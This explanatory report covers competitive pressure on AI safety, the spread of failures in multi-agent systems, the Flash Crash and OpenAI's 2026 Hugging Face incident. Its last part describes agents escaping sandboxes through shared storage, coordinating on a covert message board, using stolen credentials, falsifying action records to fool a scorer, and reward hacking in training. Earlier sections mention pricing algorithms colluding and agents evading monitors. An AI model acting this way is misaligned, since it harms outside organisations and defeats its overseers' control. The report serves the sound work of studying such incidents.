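Safety work at an AI company is easy to neglect because the resources it uses are much more visible than the harm it prevents. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. Managers can see that use every day, but a break-in the system prevents may never appear in any record. Measuring safety work more closely helps only if the measure is good. A company judged by the number of audits it completes, for example, has a reason to prefer easy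 audits.

### Anthropic's pledge and the White House accord

A policy change at Anthropic provides some direct evidence of competitive pressure. In February 2026, the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments. It had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026).

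The condition itself refers to competition, so Anthropic did consider its rivals. But the change doesn't show that the company has left any particular fault in place to keep up with them. Gan's model offers some support for Anthropic's position, since a laboratory that slows alone reduces the risk by only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. In the model, though, slowing alone still lowers the risk by 18 percentage points.

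The US government has relied on voluntary promises too. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, hire an independent auditor and appoint an independent board committee to oversee the results. Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* explains that the document imposes no penalties and assigns no federal agency to supervise compliance. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

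According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House said after a meeting on 3 December that the companies had agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the year, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They would also "aim" to have the board committees meet by then. Public deadlines make it easier to notice a company that does nothing, but they don't show whether the controls work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found limited evidence that voluntary safety measures are effective in the long term.

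The accord also places no limit on speed. In Gan's analysis, if the accord led every laboratory to raise the share of computing power it devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the laboratories would respond by racing faster, but the risk of catastrophe would still fall from 75% to about 54%. One laboratory slowing down alone could not reduce the risk as much, while a common limit on research would reduce it far more.

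### The pauses of 2026

Other decisions that year suggest that competition does not always override safety concerns. On 18 August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and that its largest planned training run remained on hold. The company said it did this because its agents had broken into Hugging Face and early evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of cyberattack ability in its safety framework. It said that stronger security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

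According to the same post, OpenAI's earlier monitoring had not covered every training and testing run in which models used tools, because the company had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI did not mention its rivals. Cost or hurry may have influenced its judgement about risk, but the post gives no evidence of this.

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. It stopped training its most capable models and had teams of agents try to escape from its sandboxes. The agents found ways to break out, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

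In a separate review, METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the reviewers had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

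Anthropic said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had also halted cybersecurity evaluations run by outside organisations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

These pauses show that companies will sometimes give up time even when no law requires it. OpenAI has cited its August pause as proof that it will slow or stop development when it can't make a system safe enough. But both of its training pauses followed incidents in which agents had already got past their limits. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI also had its reputation to protect and faced a greater risk of regulation, so it could expect to bear more of the damage from another failure. If the company in the opening example expected to bear three-fifths of the damage instead of one-fifth, pausing would cost it $10 million and save it $12 million. A purely selfish company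 might therefore have paused too.

OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is stronger evidence of restraint, because the company gave up a product launch over a fault it had found before release. OpenAI had planned to release the model to the public in October, but the model did not reliably stay within its authorised limits in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). The decision came after a summer of incidents, however, so it is weak evidence of what OpenAI would do in a quieter year.

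Fudenberg and Koh recount that in September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development across the industry to give safety research and institutions time to catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon expressed support. An open letter with over 1,300 signatures from computer scientists asked Washington to back international work on the tools needed to control the pace of development.

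Such calls are compatible with strong competition. A laboratory that would lose by slowing down alone may gain if all its rivals have to slow down too, so even one determined to win has a reason to ask for a common rule. Critics add that government intervention could protect established companies from new competitors. A long pause by a leading company with a close rival and no recent incident would be better evidence of restraint.

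## How does a failure spread from one system to others?

If a company leaves a fault in one AI system, other systems that rely on it can fail too, including some the company doesn't own. How far the failures spread depends largely on the growth factor, which is the average number of further failures that each failure causes.

### When chains die out

Mathematicians call such a chain a branching process. They first studied it in the nineteenth century to explain why some family names disappear, and epidemiologists now use it to model disease outbreaks.

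Let m be the growth factor and T the expected total number of failures, including the first. The first failure causes m others on average, and each of those starts a chain with the same expected total, so T = 1 + mT. If m is below 1, this gives T = 1/(1 − m).

If m is above 1, the expected total has no limit, but a chain may still end early. The chance of this depends on how much the number of further failures each failure causes varies around its average. The table assumes that each failure has many small, independent chances of causing another.

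| Growth factor | Expected total from one failure | Chance that the chain dies out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 100% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 100% |
| 1.2 | No limit | 69% |
| 2 | No limit | 20% |

Even at 1.2, more than two-thirds of chains end on their own. But if ten unrelated failures each start a chain, the chance that all ten die out is about 2%.

A chain of failures that continues past its early rounds spreads until too few vulnerable systems remain to sustain it. Suppose 10,000 agents share a weakness, any of them can affect any other, and each can fail only once. If the growth factor starts at 1.2, it drops to 1 when a sixth of the agents have failed, because a sixth of the connections then lead to agents that can't fail again. The latest failures still cause some others, so the chain typically reaches about 31% of the agents before it ends. If the factor starts at 2,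 the chain typically reaches about 80%.

The formula for T assumes that every failure has the same chance of causing others, that chains don't affect each other, that there are always more vulnerable systems and that nobody intervenes. Real agents meet none of these conditions exactly. Staff may disconnect agents after the first few failures, which lowers the growth factor. If the failures overwhelm the reviewers, more mistakes get through and the factor rises.

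### Why past averages mislead near 1

A company could estimate its growth factor from past incidents, but when the factor is near 1, a small error in the estimate greatly changes the expected total. If the estimate is 0.95, give or take 0.04, the expected total could be anything from 11 to 100.

Most chains are also much shorter than the average. With a growth factor of 0.99, the average chain contains 100 failures, yet about half of all chains contain only one or two, because a few enormous chains raise the average. Even if the company had records of 100 separate chains, its estimate of the average length would have a standard error of about 100, as large as the average itself. A short record will often contain none of the enormous chains and make the system look safer than it is.

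Unequal connections make the spread of mistakes harder to detect. Imagine that 99 of every 100 agents pass their mistakes to nobody, but the hundredth coordinates the others and passes each of its mistakes to 90 of them. The growth factor, which is the average number of further mistakes each one causes, is 0.9. Yet someone who examined 50 mistakes made by randomly chosen agents would have about a 60% chance of finding none that caused another.

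The growth factor can also change after the company has measured it. If the factor is 0.9 and the company gives each agent an eighth more connections, it rises just above 1, even though no agent has become less reliable. In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) use the term "phase transition" for a sudden change in a whole network after a gradual change in its connections. They expect networks of AI agents to be larger, faster and more densely connected than the human networks they replace, which would make such transitions harder to diagnose.

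### When one agent's output is another's input

The growth factor is the number of systems a mistake reaches multiplied by the chance that each one acts on it. If six agents read another agent's output and each has a 20% chance of acting on a mistake in it, the growth factor is 1.2. With four agents, it is 0.8.

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, gives an invented example of a manufacturer with four agents. The first misreads a sales chart and forecasts demand for 105,000 units instead of 10,500. The second orders materials for 105,000, the third reorganises the factory, and the fourth books lorries and warehouses. A human buyer might have questioned a tenfold jump, but Reid and colleagues argue that agents based on language models usually accept what other agents tell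 them.

Hammond and colleagues tested how information deteriorates as AI models pass it on. GPT-4 wrote ten factual questions about each of 100 BuzzFeed news articles. GPT-3.5 then rewrote the articles repeatedly in different styles, such as for teenagers or with humour, and answered the questions from each new version. The share of correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, so each rewrite lost roughly 6% of the remaining correct answers.

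Errors that simply add up could produce this decline, so the experiment doesn't show that one distortion made the next more likely. Asking for a humorous version also encourages a model to change the content. GPT-3.5 is also far weaker than current models. The more useful lesson is that the model couldn't correct mistakes against the original article, because each rewrite started from the previous version.

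Mistakes can compound when agents treat agreement as evidence. Suppose one agent guesses that a customer is dishonest, a second agrees because the first sounded confident, and eight more join them. An eleventh agent sees ten matching opinions, all based on one guess. Reid and colleagues call this conformity bias. Each agreement puts more pressure on the next agent to agree, so a group can become confident in a claim that none of its members had good reason to believe.

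### Shared memory and tools

Agents can affect each other through anything they share. If one agent introduces an error into a program that calculates refunds, every agent that uses the program will get refunds wrong. Agents can also create new connections themselves, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026 when they exchanged messages on an unsanctioned board.

A wrong note in a shared database can keep causing failures for as long as it stays there. Suppose each agent that reads it has a 2% chance of acting on it and recording a wrong note of its own. If staff delete each wrong note after 20 agents have read it, each one leads to an average of 0.4 new ones, and the errors eventually die out. If staff take longer to find each note and 100 agents read it first, the average rises to 2, and the errors can keep multiplying.

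Many of the experiments on this kind of spread involve deliberate attacks. In one that Hammond and colleagues summarise, false information planted in a single agent spread to others through group chats and persisted in the stored documents that other agents consulted. In another, a single manipulated image spread through a simulated network of up to a million agents, and the number of steps needed to reach them all grew only logarithmically with the network's size. For example, if the number of affected agents doubles each round, it takes 20 rounds to get from one agent to a million, but only one more to reach two million.

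*Agents of Chaos* (2026) also examined how agents behave when people try to mislead them. An AI-generated entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *Risks of Autonomous AI Agent Interactions and Governance Challenges*, describes adversarial research in which interacting agents escalated errors and caused large-scale disruption. The entry classes the research as evidence of a hazard, not an incident, because the harm occurred in tests.

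These studies probably overstate how far an ordinary mistake would spread, because an attacker can choose material that agents are likely to pass on. They are better evidence that the connections exist and that agents don't reliably block what comes through them.

### Delegated tasks

An agent that delegates part of its work passes on instructions as well as information. If it leaves something out, the next agent may competently do the wrong task. Suppose a manager asks an agent to clear a backlog of refunds without paying doubtful claims, and the work passes through five handovers. If each handover preserves the condition about doubtful claims 95% of the time, the condition reaches the last agent about 77% of the time. In the other 23% of cases, the last agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still pay claims the manager wanted it to refuse.

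A failure can also spread when two agents interpret the same word differently. In another invented example from Reid and colleagues, an agent that manages an electricity grid reports that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is no longer about to fail. A second agent takes this to mean the problem is over and tells residents they can use power normally. The surge in demand overloads the substation and causes a worse blackout. Checking each agent separately might not reveal the problem, since each uses the word correctly for its own job.

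### Identical copies

Copies of one model share its weaknesses, so they can all fail at once without influencing each other. The growth factor of such a common-cause failure can be zero, and cutting the connections between the agents would not prevent it.

Similarity between systems also affects how mistakes spread. In the earlier example, six others read an agent's output, and each had a 20% chance of acting on a mistake. If the readers are identical, a fifth of mistakes might mislead all six while the rest mislead none. Each mistake would still mislead 1.2 readers on average, but most would stop immediately, and those that spread could multiply sixfold in each round. The company could therefore learn very little about the next mistake from seeing several fail to spread.

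### When every agent does its job

Sometimes a group of agents produces a bad result even though none of them makes an obvious mistake. In an invented case from Reid and colleagues, a retailer's forecasting agent predicts a surge in demand for old games consoles. The stock agent orders enough to meet that demand at the current price, while the pricing agent raises the price by 250% to profit from it. Either decision would have made sense without the other, but customers stop buying at the higher price just as the consoles arrive.

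Simple rules can produce equally strange results. Hammond and colleagues describe two pricing programs on Amazon in 2011 that raised prices in response to each other until both listed a biology textbook for about $24 million. For example, suppose one seller always charges 25% more than its rival, and the rival always charges 1% less than the first seller. Each round would raise both prices by about 24%, and a $50 book would pass $1 million in 47 rounds.

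Pricing programs can also learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Suppose two shops sell the same toy, which they buy for $6. Each day, 100 customers buy from the cheaper shop, or split evenly if the prices match. If both shops charge $10, each makes $200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to $9 makes $300 that day, but if its rival responds and both prices fall to $7, each makes $50 a day. The shop that cut its price gains $100 once, then loses $150 a day while prices stay at $7. A program that learns from its profits can discover that it earns more by keeping the price at $10.

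Emilio Calvano and colleagues (2020) found that pricing programs in simulated markets learned by trial and error to charge more than the competitive price, even though they couldn't communicate and nobody had told them to collude. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its own in response, and prices then gradually recovered. Sara Fish and colleagues (2024) found that agents based on large language models also reached high prices, and that small, apparently harmless changes to the agents' instructions affected how high the prices went.

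Hammond and colleagues also cite some evidence from real markets. A 2020 study of German petrol stations by Stephanie Assad and colleagues found that profit margins rose by 9% after stations with local competitors adopted pricing algorithms. The researchers didn't choose which stations adopted the software, so other differences between stations might explain part of the rise. Hammond and colleagues acknowledge that most research on collusion between AI systems is still speculative or limited to simple settings.

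The shops in this example wouldn't regard the high price as a failure, because each program is earning its owner more money. The customers bear the cost. Making each program follow its owner's wishes more closely would not help the customers, and might make the problem worse.

### Does alignment carry over to groups?

An AI system is aligned if it acts according to people's intentions or values. In *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, Großmann (2026) argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned systems need not be aligned as a group. Aligning the group would not be enough either, because the group would then interact with people, companies and governments whose incentives might change. Developers would have to establish alignment again at each level.

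As a point of logic, a single counterexample is enough to show that alignment doesn't always carry over, and the retailer's agents come close to providing one. How often this happens in practice is a harder question. Großmann cites several experiments from 2026:

- Shen and colleagues built organisations of agents from models trained to follow the principles Anthropic wrote for its Claude models. The organisations achieved business goals more effectively than single agents but did worse on ethical criteria.
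- De Marzo and colleagues counted an agent as aligned if it followed its own default opinion. Pressure to conform could push a whole population towards the opposite opinion.
- Nakamura and colleagues gave agents a shared cooperative goal. When the agents could communicate privately, some pursued conflicting goals and the group performed worse, though agents that discussed colluding didn't always do so.
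- Bajaj and colleagues changed only the order in which agents interacted, which could substantially alter the group's decision.

Großmann acknowledges that these experiments use different definitions of alignment and that none shows the agents were perfectly aligned beforehand. Working in a group may therefore have exposed faults the agents already had. De Marzo's definition also makes for a weak test, because an agent may have good reason to change its opinion after hearing from others.

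The character of the individual agents also matters. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes (2024) that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Groups of Claude agents cooperated about 80% to 90% of the time. Groups of GPT-4 agents started at around 70% and declined, while Gemini groups often fell below 60%. The models are old and the game was simple, but the result suggests that individual training still makes a difference once agents interact.

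The evidence therefore supports a narrower claim than the one in Großmann's title. A developer can't establish that a group of AI systems is safe by testing each one separately, but better-behaved systems may still make a bad result less likely.

### The Flash Crash

On 6 May 2010, automated trading programs helped to produce one of the fastest falls in the history of the US stock market. The programs could affect one another without exchanging messages, because each responded to prices and trading volumes that the others were changing. Staff at the CFTC and SEC, the US agencies that regulate futures and shares, wrote the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). The agencies' commissioners expressed no view on its findings.

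Markets were already nervous that day because of the Greek debt crisis, and buyers were becoming scarce. At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a large investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large US companies. The firm had set its program to target 9% of the market's trading volume over the previous minute, regardless of the price or how long the sale took.

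This rule was weak because high volume doesn't necessarily mean many willing buyers. High-frequency traders, whose programs hold contracts only briefly, bought some of the contracts and soon began reselling them, often to each other. If 1,000 contracts change hands once, a 9% rule allows the sale of 90 more. If traders pass the same 1,000 contracts around ten times, the rule allows the sale of 900, even though no new long-term buyer has appeared.

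The E-Mini price fell about 3% in the four minutes from 2:41. Other traders bought the cheaper E-Minis and sold matching shares or funds, which carried the fall into the stock market. In one 14-second period, high-frequency traders bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total volume, but increased their holdings by only about 200 contracts.

Some investors had also placed stop orders, which sell automatically once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to set off the next. In the last half-second of the fall, the E-Mini dropped 12.75 points. Nearly half of that drop took five milliseconds, as stop orders for about 400 contracts went through too quickly for a person to step in between sales.

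At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned, and when trading resumed the price steadied and soon began to recover. The Dow Jones index of leading US companies had fallen nearly 1,000 points during the day, but it regained most of the sudden drop within about 20 minutes.

People still disagree about the cause. The CFTC and SEC staff gave the large sale a central role, but CME Group (2010), the exchange's owner, objected that the firm made less than 5% of the sales in the steepest three and a half minutes. The firm sold more than half of its contracts while the price was rising. CME had an interest in defending its market, but these figures make it hard to blame the firm's selling alone.

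But they don't rule out the firm as the trigger, because in a chain with a high growth factor, the first failure may account for only a small part of the total. That also makes it hard to prove that this sale, rather than another, started the fall.

It is also unclear how much blame the high-frequency traders deserve. *The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records, identified 16 among more than 15,000 traders in the main E-Mini contract that day. It found that they didn't cause the crash and traded much as they had on previous days. But behaviour that is harmless in a calm market can make a fall worse when buyers are scarce, and later research concluded that high-frequency trading contributed in this way. In 2015, US prosecutors charged a British trader with market manipulation, which added another possible cause. He had placed large sell orders that he allegedly intended to cancel, and these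 could have made the market look weaker than it was. *Crash Cart* (Chilton, 2010), a statement by a CFTC commissioner, had already concluded that there was "no one culprit".

The price rose after the five-second pause, even though the firm's program kept selling, because other traders were willing to buy again. The pause had been long enough to stop the chain of automatic sales, but it covered only CME's own market. In the stock market, where many automated traders had withdrawn, some shares briefly traded for a penny and others for $100,000, and most prices didn't return to normal until about 3:00 p.m.

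## How did OpenAI's agents come to break into Hugging Face?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had instructed them to. The break-in followed smaller failures going back at least two months, and OpenAI's staff had noticed several of them.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack but gave few details. It promised a technical report without giving a date, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, urged OpenAI to release the details so that others in the industry could study them.

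Two accounts of the case appeared on 26 August. OpenAI's technical report traces it from the spring to the clean-up in July. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on what the agents did and wrote between 7 and 13 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote this second account. OpenAI gave them access to its records.

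### The test and its weak point

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which has 898 cybersecurity tasks. In each task, an agent must use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a "flag", a piece of hidden data that proves it got in. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it switched off the filters that normally block dangerous requests. It relied instead on isolating each agent in its own sandbox, without direct access to the internet.

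Agents often need to install software, so OpenAI left a deliberate gap in their isolation by letting them use Artifactory, a JFrog program that stores software packages and fetches new ones from outside. Many sandboxes shared one copy of Artifactory and one login. Artifactory therefore connected the agents to each other and, indirectly, to the internet, so a fault in it could defeat both kinds of isolation at once.

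Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release. Nearly all the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers. OpenAI had trained the research model to keep working on long tasks and collaborate with other agents, and both abilities mattered in the attack.

### An impossible task in May

On 8 May, during a training run, an agent received a spreadsheet task that depended on files in Google Drive. It had no internet access, so it couldn't open them. OpenAI had not meant to set an impossible task. The agent kept looking for another way to finish, tried and failed to reach the internet through Artifactory, and happened to leave a file there.

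The problem began with a broken task, and the agent's persistence made it worse. It might not have escalated if OpenAI had checked that the task was possible, or rewarded the agent for reporting that the files were missing. But this was probably not the first such episode, because OpenAI's timeline dates the earliest known file of this kind to 20 April.

On 12 May another agent needed a protein database file that it couldn't reach. It reasoned that agents elsewhere might have a copy, and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found notes like this and began to write their own. The shared login already let them read and write files in the same place, so they didn't need to break into anything. Separate logins and storage would have kept the notes private.

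By 26 May, agents had used Artifactory to reach the internet, partly by using information from the notes. Some had also used other people's Hugging Face accounts. On 13 May, an agent searching for its missing file used a login token exposed online. On 26 May, agents in unrelated research found six more tokens and used them to create a page on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI has found no evidence that this activity led to the July break-in, but it was an early sign that agents would use strangers' credentials when a task required something they couldn't otherwise get.

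An internal team noticed some of this around the same time, when it saw an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team did next, though it accepts that some early signals could have prompted a faster response. Under the definition US agencies published in October, using strangers' accounts would probably have counted as a control incident even if nothing else had followed.

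### The alert of 27 June

On 26 June, agents taking ExploitGym used a previously unknown flaw to gain administrator control of Artifactory. One of them then created a permanent account. Until 4 July, agents could run their own commands on the service, and they used the message board to share credentials and results.

On 27 June, a security tool flagged suspicious scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the run.

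This was probably the best chance to stop the chain of events. The alarm had worked, and people had read it and found the source two weeks before agents broke into Hugging Face. The mistake was in the decision that followed, unlike at Knight Capital, where staff ignored the warning emails, or at FirstEnergy, where the alarms failed silently.

OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One possible reason is that staff who expect agents to attack a practice program during a hacking test may be less alarmed when the agents attack something nearby. OpenAI also had no clear rules for this kind of event. It has since begun writing a protocol that sets out which behaviour staff must escalate and who can stop the work.

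Stopping the run would have ended its use of Artifactory, though it would not have changed what the model had learned. It might also have led someone to ask why agents in separate sandboxes were writing to each other.

### An outage and a partial repair

The agents drew attention again only after their heavy use of Artifactory knocked it offline late on 4 July. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found the unauthorised account and the other signs of administrator control.

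OpenAI took the service down and replaced it with a clean copy early on 6 July. It removed the shared login from new work, blocked the flaw that had given agents administrator control, and restricted the requests that agents could make. It also reported the flaw to JFrog. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.

These repairs addressed how the agents got in, but not why they tried. ExploitGym still contained tasks that appeared impossible, the research model was as persistent as before, and the agents still shared a service that could reach the outside world.

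According to OpenAI, responders had identified the message board on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about it or grasp its significance. This was a transparency failure within the company, because what some employees had seen did not reach the people deciding whether it was safe to restart. Those leaders could reasonably have believed they were dealing with a software flaw. Knowing that agents were cooperating across sandboxes would have given them a reason to delay the tests.

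Cutting off the agents' access to Artifactory entirely would have blocked the route they used next, but OpenAI didn't do this until 20 July, a week after the break-in ended.

### The message board returns

The repair failed less than a day after the tests resumed. The earliest agents in Wijk and colleagues' records started at about 21:00 UTC on 7 July, and OpenAI's timeline shows an agent reaching the internet again just after midnight.

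The old messages were lost when OpenAI replaced Artifactory, so the agents had to start again. They created at least two message boards on 8 July, about five hours apart. The agent that created the second, which became the main one, did not know about the first. It had concluded that its task was impossible, noticed that other agents were using the same service, and realised that it could leave them messages in folder names. In its first message, it asked for ideas.

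Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

These figures give only a rough idea of how the failure spread. Growth from one agent to 53 in three hours implies a doubling time of about half an hour, compared with nearly six hours for the growth from 53 to 76 in the next three. Later growth came partly from OpenAI launching new groups of agents on 10 and 11 July. Agents also found the board by exploring the same service, not through recruitment by other agents, so dividing one total by another doesn't give a growth factor.

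### Trying to fool a check that did not exist

Within hours, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generated its flags and could produce the right one for any task. That would have been enough for a perfect score. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and inferred that an automated scorer would also check the record of their actions and fail any agent that had not obtained the flag in the intended way. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI wasn't using such a check.

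The agents therefore spent days trying to deceive an imaginary scorer. Some tried to replace the practice programs with easier ones. Others tried to falsify the records of their actions or interfere with the scoring. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of these efforts. The agents responded to the expected check by looking for a more elaborate way to cheat, rather than by cheating less, as a developer might hope.

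One agent with a large computing budget did much of the coordinating. It sent about 10% of the assignments on the board while it was active, and agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them to others. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that originated with it.

Some agents also took risks that could help only other agents. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so it can't normally see how the scorer works. Several agents close to finishing left small programs that would send information to the board once scoring began. One of these revealed the start of the command that ran the scorer. Other agents agreed to shut down the program they were supposed to attack to see whether an easier version would replace it, even though this would almost certainly make them fail.

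The agents used the board to correct some mistakes. When an agent's experiment seemed to end its run permanently, others posted warnings not to repeat it. When one agent confidently predicted the time of the next system reset, others soon showed that the prediction was wrong. But the agents could not see how OpenAI would score them, so they did not correct their most important mistaken belief.

Wijk and colleagues think the group of agents reached some milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, however long it ran. They say it is hard to tell how much coordination helped the agents and how much it distracted them. The agents never found a general way to deceive the scorer during the period the researchers studied.

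### Three days at Hugging Face

The agents targeted Hugging Face because it might hold records of other attempts at ExploitGym or similar tests, which could show how the scorer worked. On 9 July, they took over a program that belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal and did not require a login. They later used the program as a base for attacking Hugging Face. Modal's own systems were not compromised.

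On 10 July, an agent found 14 Hugging Face users' credentials in a public dataset and shared them on the board. Early the next morning, it found a flaw that made one of Hugging Face's servers disclose confidential information, including credentials for the company's own systems. Those credentials were on the board 26 minutes later.

Before this discovery, about 20% of the agents on the board were working on Hugging Face. The share soon rose above 90%, and about 700 agents eventually took part. At 16:07 UTC on 11 July, an agent ran its own command on one of Hugging Face's servers for the first time. In under 13 hours, agents went from controlling a single process to having administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

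OpenAI reports that the agents ran commands on 41 of the processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They also downloaded four private collections of source code and copied some private data. One agent altered private code and proposed adding the change to the main version, but the change never reached Hugging Face's product. OpenAI found no effect on its own customers' data.

Sharing discoveries made each weakness much more dangerous. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 500 chance of finding a particular flaw. If they work in isolation, on average two or three will find it. If they share everything they find, there is a 91% chance that at least one will find the flaw, after which all 1,200 can use it. The board therefore raises each agent's chance of having the flaw from 0.2% to 91% without making any agent better at finding flaws.

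The attack had mostly subsided before anyone at OpenAI knew about it. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven that Wijk and colleagues identified as the main coordinators. The investigators don't know why, but suspect that an outside process ended the runs. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### Detection on 19 July

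Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken into its systems. The next day, OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the attacker had affected OpenAI's data.

The alert that led to an explanation of the break-in came on 19 July, after agents had begun attacking OpenAI's own research systems. Some of these agents ran on a different internal model and regained administrator control of Artifactory using keys and code that earlier agents had left there. The failure thus spread from one model's agents to another's through shared storage, even though the two groups did not need to run at the same time. Deleting the keys and code would have stopped it from spreading this way.

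Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours after the alert. In those hours, agents read 956 passwords, keys and other secrets from a storage system and took full control of an underlying machine.

On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had saved. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation, and that the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service had appeared in its records. OpenAI then told Hugging Face that its agents were probably responsible. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 storage areas they had used for messages. Five days later, the company stopped all training and use of the research model.

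The alert at OpenAI came nearly eight days after the first command ran on Hugging Face's servers. Even a daily check could have missed the most active part of the attack, because most of the agents stopped only about nine hours after that command. OpenAI says its new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the break-in, but checking this claim was outside Wijk and colleagues' remit.

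### What training had rewarded

After the incident, OpenAI searched the records of earlier training runs and found that the research model's behaviour had developed gradually. OpenAI's reviewers read the agents' chains of thought, which often described the cheating openly.

In one training task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software that it could study only by sending inputs to a hidden copy and looking at the outputs. The agent found a way into the place where the hidden software was stored, copied the answer and received a reward. In another task, an agent had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no option for setting the time. The agent gained control of its whole machine, changed the time and was rewarded for that too.

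OpenAI found that reward hacking of this kind increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident. In one of the runs used to train the research model, attempts to probe systems outside the task also became more common. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly level, but more serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, increased sharply.

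OpenAI believes the communication began as a side effect of legitimate training. Its models learn to work together through an official collaboration tool, and they often earn a reward for doing so. Some agents then started to cooperate through any shared service they could find, even when the official tool was switched off.

The faulty service and the training also reinforced each other. The research model was in training while the first message board and the route to the internet were open, so it could be rewarded for using them. OpenAI thinks this training probably made a message board a more obvious idea during the July tests. If so, the gap in May made a worse failure more likely in July, and replacing Artifactory closed the gap without undoing what the model had learned.

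This evidence is limited because OpenAI knew what it was looking for when it searched the records, and because the rises come from particular training runs. To measure how much the first message board contributed, researchers would need to train a similar model without a message board and compare the two. OpenAI has not reported such an experiment.

### Why the agents joined the attack

Wijk and colleagues examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour of recruitment. An AI model labelled the motives each agent expressed, and an agent could have more than one.

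| Motive in the agent's reasoning | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared systems or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Following another agent's assignment | 25 |
| Resetting the practice program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

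About 60% of these agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, and about 30% mainly wanted to find solutions or other agents' records. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions. The difference affects how far such an attack might go, because an agent that wants one answer can stop when it finds it, whereas an agent looking for any clue about the scorer has a reason to search one system after another. But the two motives were often hard to separate, and many agents had no clear idea of how breaking into Hugging Face would help them.

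Many agents wrote that the attack was outside their task, and some questioned whether it was ethical, but ethical doubts usually didn't change what the agents did. One summed up its decision as "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." The investigators found one agent that refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another asked the board for permission to email the owner of a private dataset from the hijacked program, but dropped the idea after a third agent objected that this would be social engineering.

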